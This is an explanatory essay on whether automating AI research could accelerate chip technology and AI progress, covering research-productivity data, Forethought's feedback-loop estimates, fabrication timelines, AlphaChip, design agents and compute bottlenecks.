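AI could probably cut chip design time by a large factor. Speeding up the factories, machines and experiments behind each new manufacturing process would be harder, and much of the long-run improvement comes from these. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) points out that better chips already help design their successors by powering better design software. AI could change how much of the work computers do.

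### What it took to keep the doubling going

Moore's law held for half a century partly because companies kept hiring more people to work on chips. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) estimates that doubling chip density takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

In the working-paper version, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) estimated the number of researchers from the research spending of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 makers of chip equipment. For firms that also make other things, they used patents to estimate the share of spending that went into semiconductors. They then divided the total by the average income of American men with a college degree, which gives the number of researchers the money could have hired. The count therefore treats spending on laboratories and machines as if it had also gone to hiring researchers.

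Research effort on chips rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, while transistor counts kept doubling about every two years. The average researcher therefore contributed one-eighteenth as much to the growth rate by the end of the period. Research productivity fell by 6.8 percent a year, halving about every ten years. If research effort had stopped growing, progress would have slowed. AI would therefore have to make up for any slowdown in hiring before it could speed up progress.

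There are 21.5 doublings in 43 years at two years each. If the effort rose by the same factor every time, that factor was

18^(1/21.5) ≈ 1.14

so each doubling took about 14 percent more research than the one before. The result depends on which research counts, but not by much.

| Research included | Rise in effort, 1971–2014 | Effort per doubling, relative to the last |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow: each firm's semiconductor share only | 8× | 1.10 |
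| Baseline | 18× | 1.14 |
| Broad, with conglomerates at half weight | 26× | 1.16 |
| Intel alone | 347× | 1.31 |

Intel's figure is high because it was a start-up in 1971, with 0.4 percent of the industry's research spending.

In the simple model of a hardware explosion, progress accelerates if each doubling takes less than twice the research effort of the last. A factor of 1.14 is far below that threshold. Research effort would have had to rise about three-million-fold between 1971 and 2014 to reach the threshold. If researchers' thinking were the only input and AI did all of it, the first doubling would take two years, the second 1.14 years and the third 0.65 years, and the infinite series of doublings would end after 4.7 years.

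Semiconductors are unusually favourable in this respect. Bloom and colleagues measure how quickly ideas get harder to find with a number β, the decline in research productivity divided by the growth of the technology. β is about 0.2 for chips (a 7 percent annual decline divided by 35 percent annual growth, the logarithmic rate for a two-year doubling) and more than 3 for the American economy as a whole. Research productivity in chips has fallen quickly mainly because companies expanded research so quickly, which they did because better chips were worth so much.

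### The factor since 2014

The estimate assumes a steady two-year doubling and ends in 2014, but density now grows much more slowly. The table shows what the factor would be if research effort kept rising by 6.8 percent a year and each series kept its recent or planned pace.

| Quantity | Doubling time | Effort per doubling, relative to the last |
|---|---|---|
| AI chip performance per dollar, since 2023 | 1.7 years | 1.12 |
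| Energy efficiency of AI supercomputers, 2019–2025 | 2.4 years | 1.18 |
| Logic density, imec's roadmap to A3 | 7 years | 1.6 |
| Density, at TSMC's planned pace | 10 years | 2.0 |

The factor may already be close to the threshold of 2 for density, but it is as low as ever for performance per dollar, because designers have found ways to improve chips besides increasing density. The calculation is rough because nobody has extended the research series in the same way. The AI boom has also probably raised spending faster than 6.8 percent a year, which would raise every factor in the last column.

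### How long each step takes

The model also assumes that researchers who think twice as fast finish in half the time, but thinking is only part of the work. These are typical durations for leading-edge chips.

| Step | Typical time | What takes the time | What faster thinking could save |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design a processor | 2–3 years | Writing, simulating and checking the circuits | Most of it |
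| Process a wafer | 3–4 months | More than 1,000 steps, mostly one after another | Little |
| Develop a new node | 5 years or more | Repeated test wafers, then raising the yield | Some |
| Build a factory | 2–4 years | Construction, then installing and adjusting machines | Little |
| Develop a new kind of lithography | Decades | Light sources, optics, materials and suppliers | Some |

Companies develop several nodes at once, so a new one can appear every two or three years even though each takes longer to develop.

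Suppose designers need 24 months for a processor, then four months to get the first chips from the factory and another four for a corrected version. If AI cut the design time to zero, the total would drop from 32 months to eight, a fourfold speed-up. If more thorough checking also made the first version work, the total would drop to four months. In a 2024 survey by Wilson Research Group and Siemens, only 14 percent of chip projects got working silicon at the first attempt.

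Developing a process takes far more trips through the factory. At three months per trip, engineers can fit only ten complete runs in sequence into two and a half years. They test many variations in parallel and often run only the few steps they want to study, but they still need one result before they can choose the next experiment. An AI that halved the number of runs needed in sequence would halve the wait. It could not make a layer of hafnium oxide grow faster, and some faults show up only after a device has run for a long time. The switch to hafnium-based insulators took more than a decade.

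New chip factories are also slow and expensive to build. John VerWey of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology found in *No Permits, No Fabs* (2021) that the average chip factory built between 1990 and 2020 took 682 days from the start of construction to production. TSMC's first factory in Arizona took about three and a half years. In 2024 the company said its three planned factories there would cost more than $65 billion, or about $22 billion each.

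That price also limits how often manufacturers would want a new process. A $22 billion factory costs $4.4 billion a year if it is used for five years, but $44 billion a year if a new process makes all of it obsolete after six months. Manufacturers reuse many of their machines from one node to the next, so the actual cost would be lower, but each new process would still have to improve chips a great deal to justify it.

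Lithography takes the longest to develop because so many things have to work together. A group in Japan projected the first images with extreme ultraviolet light in the mid-1980s, and phones with processors made that way went on sale in 2019. Developers spent some of that time waiting for money or trying approaches that failed, and a very capable AI might have avoided the failures. But even the improved High NA version, which builds on a working technology, took two and a half years to get from the first delivery to Intel, in December 2023, to chips on sale.

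### Forethought's estimate

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, make the most explicit case that chip research could contribute to an intelligence explosion. They define chip technology as all the research and design work done by companies such as NVIDIA, TSMC and ASML, and treat building more chips as a separate feedback loop. They use r for the number of times the technology doubles when the total research put into it doubles. Progress accelerates if r is greater than one.

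They reach their value in steps:

- The historical r is about 5 when all research inputs double together.
- If human thinking makes up 60 percent of the inputs, doubling only the thinking gives an r of about 3.
- Better chips also let developers train more capable models, so doubling chip performance more than doubles the useful AI labour. This raises r to about 6.
- The easiest improvements are gone, which brings r back down to perhaps 4.
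- Many experts think the current technology is near its limits. Davidson and colleagues lower the estimate again for this reason, without giving a number, but still consider r "comfortably above 1".

They estimate, very roughly, a 65 percent chance that this loop alone would sustain accelerating progress. The estimate leaves out regulation and other deliberate limits, and they call the note rough.

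The starting value of 5 is well supported. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses Davidson's estimate of 5.2 (range 4.3 to 7.1), which is based on data on graphics processors from 2006 to 2022. The factor of 1.14 from Bloom and colleagues also gives a value of about 5, because five increases of 14 percent multiply to about two. The later steps are judgments. The starting value is also much lower for density alone. If each doubling takes twice the effort of the last, r is about 1 for all inputs. The 60 percent share lowers it to 0.6 and the gain in capability raises it to 1.2, before any allowance for diminishing returns or physical limits. The estimate of 65 percent therefore depends on designers continuing to find large gains that don't come from density.

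### Can thinking replace experiments?

Multiplying r by 60 percent assumes that extra thinking can always make up for a lack of equipment, though with diminishing returns. A thousand times as much thinking with the same laboratories would then make research about 63 times faster (1,000^0.6).

Suppose instead that 40 percent of the time goes into physical steps that nobody can skip. Then even unlimited thinking would speed up research by a factor of at most 2.5 (1/0.4). We can't tell from past spending which assumption is closer to the truth, because companies bought researchers and equipment together. Chip research probably falls between the two. Simulation replaces some experiments, and better theory makes others unnecessary, but a manufacturer still has to process real wafers to find out its yield.

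Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, reply that bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth in their model if task automation advances fast enough. This reply works for chips only if automation extends to the physical tasks. Even then, a robot that installs a machine faster does not speed up the chemistry inside it.

### Whether progress accelerates, and how fast

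Inferring the future from r has another problem. In the conventional test, which Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* describes for software, a loop explodes if the technology has historically grown faster than the research behind it. Chips pass easily, since the technology has grown by 35 percent a year and the research by 6.8 percent. But the industry expanded its research gradually over decades, while AI could multiply it within a year or two. Bloom and colleagues expected the "stepping-on-toes" effect to be worse for a sudden doubling of research than for a gradual one.

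Multiplying current research effort by n makes progress n^λ times faster. A second exponent, φ, describes how much harder each improvement makes the next. The historical data determine the ratio r = λ/φ much better than they determine λ. *GATE* starts with a λ of 0.4 but lowers it to 0.14 for hardware to allow for the limited role of human research. With 0.14, a thousandfold increase in research effort makes progress only 2.6 times faster.

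Suppose chips double in performance every two years and research input rises in proportion. On the central estimate of their physical limit, conventional chips have room for about nine doublings of energy efficiency.

| λ | φ | r = λ/φ | Time for nine doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.19 | 5.2 | 4.6 years |
| 0.4 | 0.077 | 5.2 | 8.6 years |
| 0.14 | 0.077 | 1.8 | 15 years |
| No feedback | – | – | 18 years |

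All three loops accelerate because r is above one in each. In the slowest, the interval between doublings shrinks by only 4 percent each time, and the chips reach their limit in 15 years instead of 18. So an r above one can produce either a dramatic explosion or a change that would be hard to notice in the data.

None of these times includes a minimum delay. Davidson and colleagues call chip technology "virtual", so in their account better AI leads directly to better technology. AI can improve a design file directly, but new chips speed up research only after a factory has made them and they have replaced the old ones. If a company replaces a quarter of its chips with ones that are twice as fast, its total computing power rises by only 25 percent. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, a companion note from Forethought, does discuss delays, and ranks them as shortest for software, longer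 for chip technology and longest for chip production.

Progress in chip technology would plausibly accelerate if AI can do all the research. But this is a much weaker reason to expect a fast explosion, because Ord's argument depends on how long one turn of the loop takes, which r does not measure.

### AlphaChip and the dispute over it

AI systems already do some of the design work for AI chips. The best-known example is AlphaChip, a Google system that arranges a chip's large blocks, such as memories. The designer has to place dozens or hundreds of these blocks so that the wires between them are short but not too crowded. AlphaChip places the blocks one at a time, gets a score for the finished layout, and learns from many attempts. Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2021 that in under six hours it produced layouts at least as good as those that took human experts months.

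Other researchers doubted the comparison. Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023), at the University of California, San Diego, rebuilt the method as best they could from the paper and the code Google had released. Their version mostly did worse than human experts, a commercial tool and simulated annealing, a search method from the 1980s. Igor Markov, whose work on the limits of computation is discussed above, argued that the *Nature* paper left out important details and compared AlphaChip with weak alternatives. By then he worked for Synopsys, which sells chip design software.

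Goldie, Mirhoseini and Jeff Dean of Google replied in 2024 that the San Diego group had not trained AlphaChip on other chips first, had used much less computing power, and had stopped training too early. *Nature* reviewed the original AlphaChip paper, did not retract it, and published an addendum with more detail about the method.

Google's use of the layouts in several generations of its TPU chips is good evidence that they work, but weaker evidence that no other method would have done as well, because outsiders can't test rival tools on confidential designs. The gain Google claims is also modest. It says that AlphaChip placed 25 blocks of its 2024 chip, Trillium, with wires 6.2 percent shorter than in human experts' layouts. This saves about 6 percent of the energy those wires use.

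### AlphaEvolve and design agents

In AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, a language model proposes changes to program code, an automatic test scores each version, and the best ones become the starting point for further changes. Engineers gave AlphaEvolve the code for a circuit that TPUs use to multiply grids of numbers, and it found bits the circuit didn't need. Human designers confirmed that the simpler version was correct, and Google included the change in an upcoming chip.

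A model running on TPUs improved the design of a TPU. But according to Google DeepMind's own paper, software used later in the design process independently found the same improvement. The result shows that a language model can make a correct change to a highly optimised circuit, but it is little evidence of how much better chips would become.

OpenAI had a similar experience with the chip it is developing with Broadcom. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said in October 2025 that the company's models had found large savings in chip area. He thought human designers could have found the same savings, but would have needed another month.

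Newer agents take on the whole sequence of design steps. In March 2026 the start-up Verkor reported that its agent, Design Conductor, had turned a 219-word description into a complete layout for a small processor in 12 hours. In simulation, the layout met its timing target of about 1.5 gigahertz, and the processor performed roughly as well as a cheap laptop processor from 2011. No factory can make the design as it stands, because it used a model of a 7 nm process that universities created for teaching and research. A processor for a data centre is also far larger and has to work with real memory, packaging and software. Still, a small processor used to take a team months to design, so this result is direct evidence that AI can shorten the thinking part of the schedule.

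Goldie and Mirhoseini, who led the work on AlphaChip, hope to go much further. They founded Ricursive Intelligence to build AI that designs the chips on which better AI will run. The company raised $300 million in January 2026, but that isn't evidence that it has achieved results.

### A better design or a better process

All of these systems produce better designs for a manufacturing process that already exists. Such improvements can reach customers quickly, since they need no new factory and AI can test most of them in simulation. But each process limits how much better design can improve a chip. If AI needed only two years to find the sevenfold saving that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought possible from 15 years of better circuit design, chips would gain nearly three doublings in those two years, but further progress would then require better transistors and wires.

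AI and fast computing also help with manufacturing processes. Light spreads as it passes through a mask, so manufacturers have to distort the mask's pattern to get the intended shape on the wafer. NVIDIA says its cuLitho software can calculate the distorted pattern overnight, which used to take two weeks. That saves nearly two weeks of computing, but every wafer still takes months to process.

AI could help most by choosing better experiments. Researchers screened ruthenium compounds for thinner wires by calculation, so they didn't have to make most of the candidates. A much more capable system could do the same for insulators, contacts and stacked transistors, and might find a good material in weeks. A manufacturer would then have to deposit it evenly across a 300 mm wafer, check that it survives the hundreds of steps that follow, and run enough wafers to show that billions of devices on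 each chip work.

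## Could AI progress accelerate even if chips improved slowly?

AI progress could in principle accelerate even if chips stopped improving. Progress depends on effective compute, which is physical computation multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. Developers can raise effective compute by finding better algorithms or by buying more chips of the same kind.

Most of the recent growth comes from these two sources. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, use an estimate that algorithms become three times as efficient each year. Training compute has grown about fivefold a year, so effective compute has grown about 15-fold a year. Better chips contribute a factor of 1.6, or about a sixth of the total on a logarithmic scale.

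### How much room each route has

Davidson and colleagues estimate that better software could raise effective compute by about 13 orders of magnitude. They estimate that making more chips could add about 5 orders of magnitude using energy captured on Earth, and about 9 more if solar panels in space captured the Sun's entire output.

The software figure starts from human learning. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, explain the usual calculation: a brain that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second for 30 years, or about 10⁹ seconds, uses 10²⁴ FLOP to reach productive adulthood. The rest of the estimate goes as follows:

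- GPT-6, then a future OpenAI model, would take 10²⁹ FLOP to train. This assumes the same increase from GPT-4 to GPT-6 as from GPT-2 to GPT-4.
- If an operation in the model is as useful as one in the brain, the model needs 100,000 times as much computation to learn as a person does. Matching the brain would save 5 orders of magnitude.
- Software could also do better than the brain. People spend little of their lives in focused study, and evolution searches blindly. Better data and better learning methods might add 4 to 12 orders of magnitude.
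- The total is 9 to 17, with a midpoint of 13.

Davidson and colleagues call the note rough, and its result depends heavily on the assumptions. Published estimates for the brain go up to 10²¹ FLOP/s. At that rate, a human upbringing would take 10³⁰ FLOP, more than the model's training, and the estimated saving from matching the brain would fall from 5 orders of magnitude to minus 1. The largest models of early 2025 took close to 10²⁶ FLOP, and if a model of that size could automate AI research, matching the brain would save only 2 orders of magnitude. The estimate of 4 to 12 orders of magnitude for surpassing the brain is a judgment, not based on a physical law comparable to Landauer's limit for chips.

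Even 7 orders of magnitude would be 23 doublings, while the central estimate for conventional chips is about nine. At the recent rate of threefold improvement a year, developers would take 27 years to use up 13 orders of magnitude.

The production figure is based on how much energy chips could use. Davidson and colleagues estimated that AI chips used 0.1 to 0.3 percent of the world's electricity, a share that could perhaps rise a hundredfold. Solar power on Earth could raise total energy capture about 3,000-fold, and multiplying the two factors gives 300,000. But 3,000 times today's energy use is about a third of the sunlight that reaches the planet. The estimate describes what is physically possible, and reaching it would require construction on a scale far beyond anything people have attempted.

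### An explosion in software alone

Eth and Davidson define a software intelligence explosion as accelerating AI progress on a fixed stock of hardware. It would begin once AI systems could do all the work of AI research. Because it needs no new factories, each round of improvement could be much shorter than in chip development.

As with chip technology, progress accelerates if r is above one, though r is now measured in doublings of software efficiency. Eth and Davidson cite estimates of 1.4 for image recognition (range 0.8 to 2.4), 0.8 for computer chess and 3.5 for programs that solve a standard type of logic puzzle. They raise their overall estimate to between 1 and 4 because these studies leave out many improvements in what AI can do. They then lower it to between 0.5 and 2 because researchers had a growing supply of computing when they made the past gains.

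That range includes both accelerating and slowing progress. Suppose the first doubling takes a month. With an r of 2, each doubling takes 0.71 times as long as the last, and the infinite series of doublings would take 3.4 months in total if nothing else intervened. With an r of 0.5, each takes twice as long as the last, and software doubles only three times in the first year. Eth and Davidson give a 30 to 60 percent chance of a software explosion if hardware stays fixed and people don't deliberately slow it down.

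Training also takes time. If the first new model takes two months to train and each later one takes three quarters as long as the one before, any number of training runs fit into eight months. Developers have to use some of their efficiency gains to shorten the runs. A 30-fold improvement in efficiency could cut a run to a third of its length and leave a factor of ten for a more capable model. If training runs have a minimum length, Ord's theorem rules out a singularity.

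### Why algorithm research needs computing

Researchers test ideas for better algorithms by training models, which takes computing power. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calls this need for computing power one of the strongest objections to a software explosion. A million AIs doing research may achieve little if they have to share the computers that a thousand people used before.

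How serious this is depends on whether thinking and computing are substitutes or complements. With substitutes, more of one can make up for a shortage of the other. With complements, each is of little use without the other. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. Suppose thinking L and computing K both equal 1 at the start and matter equally. Research effort is then

(½K^s + ½L^s)^(1/s), where s = (σ − 1)/σ

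The table shows what happens when a laboratory gets more thinking but no more computing.

| σ | Relationship | Effort with 10 times the thinking | Effort with 1,000 times the thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Perfect complements | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | Complements | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 1 | Borderline | 3.2 | 32 |
| 2.58 | Substitutes | 4.6 | 330 |

Running more AI researchers can at most double the laboratory's effort if σ is 0.5, but can increase it without limit if σ is above 1.

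Eth and Davidson suggest several ways around a shortage of computing. Better algorithms reduce the computing each experiment needs. Researchers can also experiment on small models and extrapolate, as OpenAI did when it predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing. Automated researchers with plenty of time to think could catch errors before an experiment starts and stop it once the result is clear. These methods work less well if important effects appear only in the largest models.

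### Four laboratories and two answers

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure σ from the behaviour of four AI laboratories (OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek). They collected 27 yearly observations of staff numbers, wages, computing prices and computing use between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to wages in those years. If computing is a good substitute for staff, the laboratories should have responded by using much more of it per employee.

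Whitfill and Wu estimated σ in two ways. When they measured research computing in raw operations, they got 2.58, which makes computing and labour strong substitutes. When they counted how many experiments near the size of the largest models a laboratory could run, they got −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value near zero means the two are nearly perfect complements.

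Both results come from the growing share of research money that laboratories spent on computing. The price of each operation was falling, so laboratories seem to have been replacing an expensive input with a cheap one. But the largest models grew so quickly that an experiment at their scale became more expensive, even relative to wages. Laboratories spent a growing share on computing even as these experiments became more expensive, so they probably can't do without it.

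The data can't show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had one figure for how OpenAI split its computing between research and training in 2024, and they applied that ratio to every laboratory and year. A constant error in the ratio would not affect σ, but changes in the true ratio could. The result for raw computing also depends on how computing prices are calculated. Another method lowered σ from 2.58 to 0.89, slightly on the side of complements.

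The choice matters because, in their model, complements make a software explosion implausible. An explosion would require algorithms to make further discoveries so much easier that a fixed team of human researchers could set one off without AI. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* also treats the question as unresolved, because nobody knows whether useful experiments have to get bigger as the largest models do.

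### Are the feedback loops strong enough yet?

Cunningham and colleagues ask how much more research a developer gets done when its AI becomes slightly more capable. That measure already includes the effect of any shortage, so they avoid estimating σ. They call progress a self-sustaining acceleration if it speeds up with no increase in outside inputs such as human researchers and computing.

In the basic model, better algorithms and more training compute produce more capable AI, which in turn helps find better algorithms. The model holds training compute fixed to isolate this loop. A fuller version adds compute for experiments and compute for running AI researchers as separate inputs, and a shortage of either can weaken the loop.

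They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many AI tests into one score. Their calculation multiplies three numbers:

- The return to research is about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year.
- Multiplying effective compute by e, or about 2.7, adds 6.5 points to the index.
- Each added point raises research effort by some fraction x, which is the least certain of the three.

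Acceleration requires 1 × 6.5 × x to exceed 1, where x is the productivity gain per point of model improvement, so x must be above about 15 percent. Anthropic's models gained 16 points between February 2025 and the release of Claude Opus 4.8, and the company's engineers reported in a survey that AI made them about four times as productive. Even if the entire fourfold gain came with those 16 points, x would be only about 9 percent. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is probably too high.

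Tripling efficiency adds about seven points, which at 9 percent a point raises research effort 1.9-fold. That falls short because the next tripling takes three times as much research as the last. If no other inputs grew, it would take about 1.6 times as long.

Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop is not yet strong enough but is getting stronger. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. The increase is good evidence that its researchers use AI much more, but it doesn't measure how much faster they make discoveries.

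The 15 percent threshold is very uncertain too. One cited estimate is that algorithms improve tenfold a year rather than threefold. If research inputs still tripled, the return to research would be about 2.1 and the threshold would drop to 7 percent, below the 9 percent observed. Faster growth in research inputs would raise the threshold again.

Some of the past gains from better algorithms may also have depended on larger computers. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate an extreme case in which capability equals min(A, T) × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. If T stays at 10, better algorithms raise capability only until A reaches 10, when capability levels off at 100. Evidence from language models suggests that algorithmic progress has been faster at large scale. But researchers may have looked for algorithms that suit large computers because they expected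 to have such computers. If the supply of compute were fixed, they could look for algorithms that make better use of small training runs.

Running AI systems as researchers also uses computing that could otherwise go to experiments and training. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models when AI can replace human research labour, but leaves the division of computing among these uses to later work.

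### Making more chips of the same kind

More chips would relieve a shortage of computing, and AI can help pay for them. Cunningham and colleagues describe an economic loop in which better AI earns more money, which buys more computing, which produces better AI. In principle this loop could sustain acceleration on its own, but they expect it to be slower than the software loop.

Adding chips at a steady rate does not cause acceleration. *More compute -> people run more experiments -> higher chance to discover better algorithms*, on the forum LessWrong, points out that the product of two exponentials is still an exponential. For progress to accelerate, the growth rate of chip production would have to rise, and current shortages make even steady growth difficult.

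Power is scarce in many places. The insurance broker Howden estimates that data centres' power demand is growing by 19 percent a year and the grid by 2 percent (Arshad, *A ‘mismatch in timing’*, 2026). Renewable power plants take one to five years to complete, and work on transmission lines can take three to five times longer (Tom's Hardware, *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*, 2026). Some companies therefore generate power on site, but turbine blades are also in short supply.

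Memory is another constraint, because an AI processor needs fast memory chips packaged beside it. Making twice as many processors won't double the number of finished products if memory production stays the same. The International Energy Agency (IEA) expects shortages of memory, advanced packaging and power equipment to last for years, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026).

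Even so, supply has grown quickly. The IEA tracked 93 large AI sites. Their combined capacity rose about tenfold in two years, to 17 gigawatts in September 2026, and would reach about 50 gigawatts when the sites are complete. Investment in data centres of all kinds was $565 billion in 2025.

If chips stopped improving, this growth would become much harder to afford. The table assumes that AI computing grows 2.5-fold a year for five years, slower than the recent 3.3-fold yearly growth in the world's stock of AI chips that Cunningham and colleagues cite. It starts from the IEA's figures for investment and for the tracked sites. In the middle column, performance per dollar and energy efficiency keep improving at their recent rates of 49 percent and 34 percent a year.

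| After five years | Chips keep improving | Chips stop improving |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly investment | $7.5 trillion | $55 trillion |
| Power for the tracked sites | 380 gigawatts | 1,700 gigawatts |

The amounts in the right-hand column are nearly half of the world's economic output and nearly half of its electricity. The middle column is also far above the IEA's outlook of a total of $4 trillion in further investment by 2030. Computing growth will therefore probably slow whether or not chips improve, unless AI can greatly increase incomes and the speed of construction.

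### If chips stopped improving

If chips stopped improving, the chip technology loop would end, and better chips would no longer contribute their factor of 1.6 to the growth of training compute. Training compute would still grow by a factor of 2.5 to 3 each year until money, power or the length of training runs limited it.

A software explosion would still be possible, since by definition it uses existing hardware. It would be more likely if AI researchers could learn most of what they need from small experiments. If they needed ever more experiments on the largest models, a halt in chip improvement would be a much greater obstacle, because each additional experiment would require more chips and electricity.
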